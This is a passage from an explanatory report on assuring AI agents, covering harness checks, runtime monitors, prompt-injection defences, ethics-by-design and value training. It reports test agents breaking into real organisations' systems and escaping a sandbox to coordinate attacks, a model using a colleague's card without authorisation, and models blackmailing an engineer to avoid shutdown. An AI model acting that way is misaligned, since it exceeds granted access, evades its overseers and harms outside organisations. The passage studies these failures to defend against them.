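An agent with a valid signature and permission can still submit the wrong amount. Checking signatures and permissions limits the damage and establishes who is responsible, but someone still has to check that the request itself is correct.

### Human factors and interface specifications

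Conventional engineering has two established ways to make cooperation dependable. Human-factors engineers design equipment around what people can perceive, remember and do. Interface specifications set out exactly what two systems may send each other.

Farrell and colleagues describe a precise handover rule for BERT 2, a robot that helps a person assemble a table by passing over the legs. Before the robot lets go of a leg, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure must all be right. Engineers studied this rule with formal verification and simulated tests. A click on "approve" gives a harness much less information, since it doesn't show whether the person has read the request.

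The method of testing people and equipment together carries over well to agents. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is an example, and a company could repeat it with its own staff. But the results are harder to generalise because an agent that writes its own requests can word them in many ways. An employee might question "Pay €900 to a new account" but approve "Finalise the routine correction to claim 114", even if both describe the same payment. The harness can prevent this by composing the approval prompt from the tool call itself. It should also stop the agent from asking for passwords, which NIST warns can happen when agents can ask users free-form questions.

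For two conventional systems, a specification might require an amount in euro cents, a three-letter currency code and a date. An engineer can test every field and reject a message that breaks the rules. Agents can exchange messages like this one instead:

> Please sort out Thursday's hotel. She'd rather stay under 200 a night, but the conference hotel is fine if there's nothing else.

The message omits the currency and who decides that there is nothing else. If the second agent shortens it to "book a hotel, around 200", the condition on the conference hotel is lost. Both messages arrive intact, so a test of the connection would pass. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that changing the protocol that carried messages had no systematic effect on results, whereas the content of the messages caused failures. In one run, a security agent marked a software package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge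 of the release shipped it because the label could not stop the release.

Developers can put such conditions back into fields that software enforces. A message can carry the spending limit, currency, expiry time and source of each claim in fields alongside its text, and a "block" field can make the harness refuse the release. Interface testing then works for those fields much as it does for conventional software. But it can't show that two agents interpret the remaining text the same way, or that a source named in a field supports the claim.

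## Resilience to faults, attacks and the agent's own errors

Some errors will get past every check on an agent's work, so developers also have to limit the damage an error can do. Resilience means building an agent to anticipate disturbances, withstand them, recover and adapt. Suppose the accounting system goes down while the expense agent is submitting a batch of claims. A resilient agent anticipates outages by giving each claim its own number, withstands this one by holding the remaining claims, recovers by finding out which claims went through, and adapts by sending smaller batches in future.

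Resilience overlaps with robustness, fault tolerance and security, which are narrower properties. A robust agent keeps performing well when conditions change, but it may have no way to recover once it fails. A fault-tolerant system keeps working when one of its parts breaks, often because it has a spare. A secure system resists people who intend harm.

Agents can competently pursue the wrong action, a source of disturbance that conventional designs rarely consider. An agent that has misjudged its task may work around a safeguard as it would any other obstacle, which a broken sensor cannot do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to buy a ticket but had no card of its own. It noted that using a colleague's card without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, then decided to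 go ahead because it was in a test environment. It was right about the environment, but this reasoning is dangerous whenever an agent mistakes a real environment for a test.

### Limiting what an error can do

Least privilege reduces the harm from mistakes nobody predicted. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) illustrates this with an agent that diagnoses electrical faults in a fleet of autonomous service vehicles. The agent can read the vehicles' data and run simulations but can adjust a vehicle only in small, reversible ways. A slip in its reasoning is therefore unlikely to cause an accident.

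Limits on spending and speed put a ceiling on the loss:

maximum loss = limit per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

An expense agent that can pay 20 claims an hour, at up to €500 each, could lose €30,000 in three hours. A total daily limit of €2,000 would cap the loss at that amount, even if nobody noticed until evening.

The harness can make some actions reversible by delaying them. It can hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties once a month. For a database, it can group related changes into a transaction, so that either all or none take effect. It can't reverse a payment that has already left the bank.

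Recovery also depends on knowing what happened. Koch (2026) points out in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that a timeout can leave the outcome of an action unknown. If the accounting system doesn't respond to a payment request, an agent that tries again may pay twice. The harness can prevent this by sending the same claim number both times, if the accounting system rejects duplicates. Koch also wants software to recheck an agent's authority immediately before an action takes effect, because the action may have changed since it was approved. For example, someone may have changed a claim from €180 to €280 after a manager approved it.

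Stopping an agent safely takes more than switching it off. If the agent has cancelled an employee's hotel booking but not yet made the replacement, an abrupt stop leaves the employee without a room. The harness should block new actions, check the results of any still in progress, and complete or reverse half-finished work. Then it should withdraw the agent's credentials and tell a person the state of the work.

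### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have an established way to use a component they can't fully verify. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but might be unsafe, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A runtime monitor decides which of them is in charge:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.
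3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The monitor allows an action only if every state that could result from it is in the safe region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. For example, a drone that is eight minutes from the exit of a mine must turn back while it still has eight minutes of battery left, plus a margin. If the monitor waits for a low-battery warning, the simple controller may be unable to save the drone, even if it works perfectly.

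The safety argument depends on the monitor, the simple controller and the boundary of *R*, so engineers don't need to prove anything about the complex controller. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable, as when a company rents a language model. Evidence from before release is still useful because, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), testing supplies the monitor's thresholds and formal verification supplies the properties it enforces.

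Monitors work best when safety depends on something that software can measure. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker. An office agent has no such distance to measure, and *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting these methods to language models, whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors, as an open question.

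Developers can still define a safe region for many office tasks, though it covers less of what people care about:

| System | Safe region | Fallback | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine drone | Enough battery to return, with a clear path | Retrace the path and land | The battery gauge is wrong |
| Agent that edits a database | Every change since the last tested backup is reversible | Switch to read-only access and restore the data | Someone has already acted on the wrong data |
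| Agent that sends email | Nothing has gone to an unapproved recipient | Keep new messages as drafts and alert a person | A message to the right client quotes the wrong price |

A fallback can't undo an email that the recipient has already read, so the monitor has to act before the agent sends anything. Holding the message is usually safe, but not if it warns a hospital ward about a dangerous test result. For urgent work, the fallback has to get the task done another way, such as by paging a doctor.

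### Rules about whole sequences of actions

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable. Reading a customer database is routine, and so is emailing a supplier, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking personal data. Ordinary access control can't catch this because it considers each action separately. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that cover the whole path. Each rule is a function:

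π(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared records) = a score from 0 to 1

The score is meant to be the probability that the action would break the rule. The shared records cover what other agents have done, so a rule can stop two agents from jointly passing secrets between departments that must stay apart. Software combines the scores as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

Suppose the expense agent has read a salary file with a sensitivity of 4 out of 5 and now wants to email a hotel. A rule against data leaks gives a score of 0.8. A rule that limits the agent to 100 steps gives 0.25, because the agent has taken 25. The combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85, and the harness might then ask for approval.

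These numbers look more exact than they are. A sensitivity of four-fifths doesn't mean that four out of five such emails would break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments and list calibration as an open problem. Yes-or-no rules, such as "no external email after reading salary data without approval", are easier to defend, and the paper expects most rules to take this form. They also need few resources to run, because the harness has to remember only a few facts, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether anyone has approved the action.

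Blocking an agent's forbidden actions doesn't ensure that it completes its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 simulated airline and retail conversations. In the version with the strictest checks, a verifier intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of conversations, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they succeeded at most 21% of the time, and almost never in complex retail tasks. Checking also at least doubled the amount of text the models processed. The software let an action through after three rejected attempts, so the verifier could not reliably stop a persistent agent.

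Agents do better if they have a safe alternative ready. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates a company's policy into formal rules, which people then check. For each task, the agent writes a plan before using any tools, and a proof program called Dafny checks the plan against the rules. For example, Dafny would reject a plan that cancels a flight booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. During the task, a monitor checks every tool call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan's remaining steps to find another way forward.

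On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents broke none of the rules, while the best alternative method complied at most 93% of the time. A monitor that blocks every violation should produce perfect compliance, so the improvement in completed tasks is more informative. Soteria's task completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative for each model and benchmark. The guarantee covers only the rules that people have written down, and only actions that pass through the monitor.

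### When test agents entered real systems

Four of Anthropic's models broke into computers belonging to real organisations during seven runs of the company's cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

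| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after losing access to its target | Almost always treated them as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Argued that it was in a simulation |
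| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three incidents it found mainly to faulty operations. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when it was given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal their actions.

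Anthropic had looked for such cases because of a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages in a shared service for downloading software. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, counts about 1,200 agents that used this message board and 700 that joined the attack. The agents also attacked OpenAI itself, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, and Meta has reported a similar incident (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

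Several barriers failed in each case:

| Barrier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | A misconfiguration left the connection open, and nobody checked it | Agents exploited unknown flaws in the download service, which could reach the internet |
| Limits on the task or access | The prompts didn't state which systems were off limits | Many agents shared one credential for the download service |
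| Safeguards used in products | Off, to measure the models' full abilities | Off, for the same reason |
| Live monitoring | No monitor stopped the runs | The monitor that reads agents' reasoning did not cover these tests |
| Response to warnings | Reviews of the logs missed the break-ins for months | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June but let the test continue |
| A safe way to stop | One model tried to abort its task eight times and couldn't | Agents kept working on tasks that no model had ever solved |

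Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had more layers, but people didn't act firmly enough on what they detected. They took the compromised download service offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July.

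The lack of a safe way to abandon a task deserves as much attention as the open network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent has less reason to look for a way out if it can report that a task is impossible and finish. OpenAI is now training its models to do this, and Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that every task has a solution.

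Both companies have also strengthened their monitoring. Anthropic's new monitor works much like the one in Simplex. If a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence can be false, and a model that believes it has reason to treat real systems as simulated.

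Better training has reduced the problem but not removed it. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the test deliberately provoked such behaviour and that the models correctly said they were in a simulation.

### Keeping untrusted text from giving orders

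One of OpenAI's agents hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its task didn't cover them. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but the text usually comes from an attacker, who might hide it in a web page, an email or a receipt.

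An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads, such as a receipt. Conventional software has a good defence against a similar attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form. Programmers send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no equally reliable separation, because it reads its instructions and the receipt as one stream of text. Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents makes an attack less likely to succeed, but as Kaptein and colleagues note, a prompt can't enforce anything.

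The harness can restore some of the separation in steps:

1. A model with no tools reads the receipt.
2. It returns only a vendor, a date and an amount, in fixed fields.
3. Ordinary code rejects anything else, such as a sentence in the amount field.
4. The agent that can submit claims sees the fields but never the receipt.

A hidden instruction could still make the reading model report €900 instead of €90, but it could not make the agent email the company's files to a stranger. This restriction makes the agent less flexible, since it can't read a handwritten note explaining that two colleagues shared the meal.

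Planning before reading gives similar protection. In Soteria, an agent writes its plan before it calls any tools, so text in a document it opens later can't alter the plan. The agent can normally depart from the plan, but a stricter mode allows only the planned steps. Rules can also restrict where data comes from. One of Soteria's rules requires a refund amount to come from the customer's booking record, which would stop an agent from using a figure in an email.

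A percentage alone says little about how well a defence works, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 300 different ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer attempts, and one who finds a message that works can reuse it. The 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials doesn't apply either, since it assumes the tests resemble normal use, and an attacker chooses unusual inputs. Fixed fields and permission checks are more dependable than filters because they limit what a successful attack can do, however many times the attacker tries.

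Anthropic tested whether withholding persuasive text would have helped a monitor catch the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the research model's incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't described it in its reasoning. Developers could run the monitor with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

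### Whether one model can check another

Several barriers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three barriers each fail once in 100 attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attacks. But if one weakness disables all three once in 1,000 attacks, they fail together about a thousand times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. OpenAI's download service was a weakness of this kind, because agents used it both to reach the internet and to communicate with each other.

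In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, which suggests that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. Some inputs were probably harder, and different people made mistakes on them. Two language models may have even more in common than those programs did, because they often learn from similar text and may come from the same developer.

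Anthropic's reruns of the incidents suggest that a second model might stop some attacks but miss others. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its attack, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. But at the equivalent point in the research model's incident, Opus 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model itself almost never declined. A majority vote among those three would have let the attack continue. This evidence is indirect, because each model was continuing another's work for a single turn rather than checking it. Still, the result resembles Knight and Leveson's finding that different versions of a program failed on the same hard cases.

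Developers should measure a checking model on the mistakes their own agent makes. Suppose an agent makes a wrong payment on one claim in 100, and a checker misses 10% of wrong payments in a general test. If the checker's errors are unrelated to the agent's, one wrong payment per 1,000 claims will get through. If the checker misses 60% of this agent's wrong payments, six per 1,000 claims will get through.

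Using the same model to act and to check is the weakest arrangement. *The Verifier Tax* used one model to plan, act and check. This may partly explain the poor results, although the study didn't test a different model as the checker. Koch accepts that giving a checking model a fresh start can reduce confirmation bias, but doesn't count this as organisational independence. Aviation's rule that someone other than the author must check the work would be hard to satisfy with a second copy of the same model.

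*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single enforcement layer is adequate for agents in safety-critical settings. The incidents support this, but they also show that the layers need to be different in kind. An agent can't use persuasive text to get past a network block, because the block doesn't interpret text. A permission check in ordinary code doesn't share a model's blind spots. A monitoring model can catch harmful actions that neither of them covers, and a person outside the project can stop a run without having to defend the project's schedule. Developers can test how independent the layers are by disabling one in a sealed environment and checking whether the others still stop the agent.

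## Ethics-by-design

Ethics-by-design is the principle of turning values into requirements from the start of development, while it is still easy to change what the agent is for and what it may do. An agent that withstands every fault and attack can still treat people unfairly. For example, the expense agent might require stricter proof from junior staff than from their managers, even though none of its parts has failed and nobody has broken in.

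Complying with the law is only part of ethics-by-design. The 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert advisory group are based on fundamental rights but, as *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) points out, they go beyond existing laws. Ethics-by-design also differs from reviewing a finished agent, because by then the company has already paid for the design. Such a review is still worthwhile, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates ethical rules into logic, calls an ethical review of the entire system essential.

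The principle also doesn't require a machine that reasons about ethics. For example, if the harness hides job titles from the model, the agent can't favour managers by title.

The first ethical decision is whether to build the agent. Hoda wants developers to ask why they should automate a task, rather than why they shouldn't. A company that asked this about expense claims might let an agent approve them but leave every rejection to a person.

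### From values to requirements

One approach is to identify which values matter and trace each one to a requirement, a process the IEEE standardised in IEEE 7000-2021. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) describe it in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* as a step-by-step method that combines innovation management, risk management and software engineering. Developers collect values from the people the system will affect, including people outside the company. They then work out what each value means, rank the values and design the system to respect them.

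In Europe, developers can start with the expert group's four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. These are still a long way from requirements. For the expense agent, the steps from fairness to a test might look like this:

| Step | Expense agent |
|---|---|
| Complaint from someone affected | Junior staff have to justify every taxi, and managers don't |
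| Value | Fairness |
| Meaning in this setting | The same claim needs the same proof, whoever makes it |
| Requirement | When testers change only the job title on a claim, the rate of requests for extra proof shall differ by less than one percentage point |
| Evidence | Results for 5,000 saved claims, each run under both titles |

The record shows why the requirement exists, and a later engineer who wants to drop the test can see whose complaint led to it. But the record is mostly evidence about the process. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the open challenges.

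### Rules that software can check

Some ethical requirements are exact enough for software to check. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere write them as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a prototype home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments.

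The team first lists what the robot can sense and do. For each principle, it then finds something the robot can detect that can stand in for it. Respect for autonomy, for example, becomes a check on whether the user agrees to a call for help, which the robot makes through speech recognition. The resulting rules each have a trigger, a response and sometimes an exception:

| Rule | When | Response | Exception |
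|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the user doesn't agree, don't call for 4 minutes |

Each rule is reasonable, but R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, so R3 forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, R2 requires a call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the rules.

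More generally, if the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, R2 sets a deadline of *a* + 2 minutes, and R3 forbids calls for the first 4. The robot has no permitted time to call if

*a* + 2 ≤ 4

so the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. Engineers don't have to spot this themselves. They translate the rules into a formal notation, and a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events, looks for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey.

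Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban on calls from four minutes to one. This removes the conflict, since a deadline of at least two minutes always falls after the ban ends. But the robot then has to respect a refusal for only one minute. Giving the smoke alarm priority, as the researchers also do at runtime, would resolve the conflict without shortening the ban. The checker can show that two rules are incompatible, but people have to decide which value should take priority.

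A second tool, which checks all the rules together, found a worse problem. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so R3 would stop the robot from calling for help when someone had collapsed. The researchers limited the ban to cases where the user is responsive. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the user responds.

Engineers can also check a design against the rules. In one candidate design, the robot was fetching ingredients when the user fell. It carried on for three minutes before abandoning the errand, and called for help after five. The checker reported this sequence as a violation of R3. However, it examined only a model of the robot. An agent built on a language model has no comparable model to check, so its developers would have to enforce most such rules in the harness.

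Other researchers have verified the choice between possible actions. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a "governor" that predicts the consequences of a robot's options and discards the less ethical ones, and they formally verified its decision-making. In related work, which *Formal Raising* (2026) summarises, Dennis and other colleagues showed that verification can establish that an agent picks the most ethical plan available under a given policy. If *r*(*p*) measures how seriously a plan *p* violates the policy, the chosen plan *p*\* satisfies

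*r*(*p*\*) ≤ *r*(*p*) for every available plan *p*

This guarantee is useful but depends on the policy and the list of plans. Suppose an employee is stranded abroad at midnight and the only available hotel costs more than the cap. If the agent's only plans are to exceed the cap or refuse the booking, it will choose the better of the two. It won't phone a manager unless someone included that in the list.

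A further limit of SLEEC rules is that, according to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), they govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall objectives. A company could therefore write excellent SLEEC rules for an agent it shouldn't have built. Calinescu and colleagues' process partly addresses this by treating cancellation as a valid outcome, for instance when stakeholders can't agree on the requirements.

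### Training a model on stated values

Developers can't write a rule for every situation an agent will meet, so they also train models to act on stated values. Anthropic does this with a constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Formal proof is of little help in showing that a model acts on such values, and most of the evidence comes from experiments. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that both verification and testing would be difficult for systems that learn new ethical principles.

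In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault that Anthropic had found in earlier models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved. They counted the data in tokens (words or parts of words).

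| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It still worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that was modelled on the test. The reasoning in the answers seems to have been essential. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

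Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, also cut the blackmail rate in the test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

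Direct training on similar dilemmas improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, which made the fault harder to detect. Because a better score on the target benchmark is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, the same concern applies to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude found training methods that improved models' scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure.

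Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some training data carried over and some didn't, but it counts against a more optimistic reading of them. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied its better methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, yet Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company that it had recognised as real.

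Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of scenarios, worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, and don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from cheating if other training rewards cheating. Value training is therefore a good way to make bad behaviour less common, but it doesn't justify removing the permission check on payments.

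### Mittelstadt's case against relying on principles

All three routes start from principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles, many of which had settled on ones close to those of medical ethics. He argues that principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

The first is a shared aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in the patient's interests. AI companies owe that kind of duty to their shareholders. Hospitals face commercial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation limits how they can respond to it. This premise still looks strong. For example, an employer buys an agent that processes expense claims to save money, and the employees whose claims it rejects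 are not the customer.

Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to detailed norms. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable account of what a good developer does. They therefore agree on words such as "fairness" that hide disagreement. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that guidelines were converging on five principles but differed substantially on what those principles meant and how to apply them. *From What to How* (2019) partly defends principles on the grounds that people would find it harder to design systems together without a common framework. That is a good reason to have principles, but it doesn't make them sufficient.

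Mittelstadt's third premise is that AI lacks proven methods for translating principles into practice. Existing methods brought values into the discussion but couldn't build a particular value into a product, and researchers had tried them mostly in universities. Of his premises, this one has weakened most since 2019. Developers now have IEEE 7000 and SLEEC rules, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes internal audits that check a system against the company's declared principles before release. But the care robot is a prototype, so calling these methods "proven" would still be too strong. Mittelstadt also argues that each step of a translation needs its own justification. Agreement on respect for autonomy, for example, doesn't show that a robot should wait four minutes rather than one.

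Finally, the medical profession can punish members who break its rules. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer usually doesn't need one. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Legislators have since passed AI laws that partly fill this gap, mostly by adding the external enforcement that Mittelstadt said was missing.

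Mittelstadt's argument shows that a company's list of principles provides almost no evidence about its agent. A buyer should ask for the requirements derived from the list, the test results and the name of someone accountable for failures. The argument doesn't show that principles are useless, and Mittelstadt doesn't claim that it does.

### Whether ethics can be a separate module

Software engineers try to keep each concern in its own part of a program so that they can change one without disturbing the others. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, argue that ethics doesn't fit this pattern. When a coding agent adds a feature, it may also decide how long to keep users' data, whether to log personal details and whether a blind person can use the new screen. Because these look like technical details, a developer may approve the code without noticing the ethical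 choices in it.

Cheong and colleagues base their argument on a review of 33 philosophy papers about AI agents. They offer five recommendations for software teams but have not tested them. For example, a team should list the choices an agent must refer to a person, and the agent should report every choice that its task didn't specify. Teams should also back up written instructions with automatic checks. Developers already put ethical statements in the configuration files that coding agents read, but nobody knows whether the agents follow them.

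The care robot seems to be a counterexample. Its SLEEC rules run as guardrails, separate from the rest of the software, which Calinescu and colleagues consider an advantage because engineers can update the rules without fully retraining the robot. Both positions are reasonable if they concern different stages of the work. A separate component can enforce a rule once someone has written it. But an ethics team working alone would probably not realize it needs a rule about data retention, because the question arises while someone is designing the database.

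### How this differs from ordinary requirements engineering

Engineers of conventional software already collect requirements from people who disagree, check those requirements for conflicts and trace them to tests. Calinescu and colleagues consider traditional methods ill-equipped for ethical norms because they involve too few kinds of people and don't handle such abstract principles. This is a fair criticism of common practice, but ethical requirements still need most of the conventional methods.

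In *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) divide Australia's eight AI principles into two groups. Five, including fairness, privacy and safety, resemble qualities that engineers already design for. The other three, transparency, contestability and accountability, concern governance, though some of them can be built as ordinary software functions, such as a way to appeal against a decision.

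Ethics-by-design differs most from conventional software assurance in how people decide what the requirements should be. Everyone involved with an aircraft's thrust reverser agrees that it should not open in flight, so engineers only need to debate how to prevent that. With an AI agent that handles expenses, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what the agent should do.

### Passing a test when people disagree

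Suppose the expense agent passes the job-title test, so it treats identical claims the same way. In both groups, it asks for extra proof on 80% of improper claims and 5% of proper ones. But 10% of junior employees' claims are improper, compared with 4% of managers' claims, perhaps because nobody has explained the policy to the junior employees. Out of 1,000 claims from each group, the agent questions 125 from junior employees, of which 45 are proper, and 80 from managers, of which 48 are proper.

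| Possible fairness requirement | Junior staff | Managers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent questions the same share of all claims | 12.5% | 8% | Fail |
| The agent questions the same share of proper claims | 5% | 5% | Pass |
| The same share of questioned claims prove to be proper | 36% | 60% | Fail |

Reasonable people could defend any of these requirements. The agent can't meet both the second and the third if it catches the same share of improper claims in each group and sometimes questions proper ones. More testing would make the percentages more precise without showing which requirement is right.

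*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a test that a system passes if its choices are similar enough to an ethicist's. The test gives a clear result, but the same system might fail when compared with a different ethicist. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, express SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true, so a user could be 70% busy rather than either busy or not. This suits vague conditions, but someone still has to decide how busy is too busy to interrupt.

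To pass, an agent must therefore meet a stated requirement, which testers can check. The right people must also have chosen that requirement in an acceptable way, which means hearing from those affected, recording their objections and giving people a way to challenge the result. Calinescu and colleagues say that developers still need better methods for negotiating requirements, including a way to decide when to stop. Mittelstadt adds that lasting disagreement is normal in ethics and not a fault to fix.

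A company can allow for disagreement between people when it tests an agent. It could ask ten people, including junior staff, managers and finance staff, to judge 200 difficult claims. If at least nine of them agree on 150 claims, then to pass, the agent must match their answer on those and refer the other 50 to a person. If the panel agreed on only 60, the company would have good reason not to let an agent decide such claims.

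## Assurance cases for agents, with a worked example

Evidence about an agent includes a panel's judgements on difficult claims, proofs of its harness rules, and the results of its trials. Someone has to decide whether this evidence is enough. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision, including why each piece of evidence supports a claim about the system and what reasons remain for doubting that claim.

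### Claims, arguments and doubts

Assurance cases grew out of safety cases, which British regulators required from dangerous industries. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation in British waters submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made in 1992 required this. The safety case made each operator responsible for asking what might go wrong on its own platform, a question a company could skip and still comply with a system of detailed rules.

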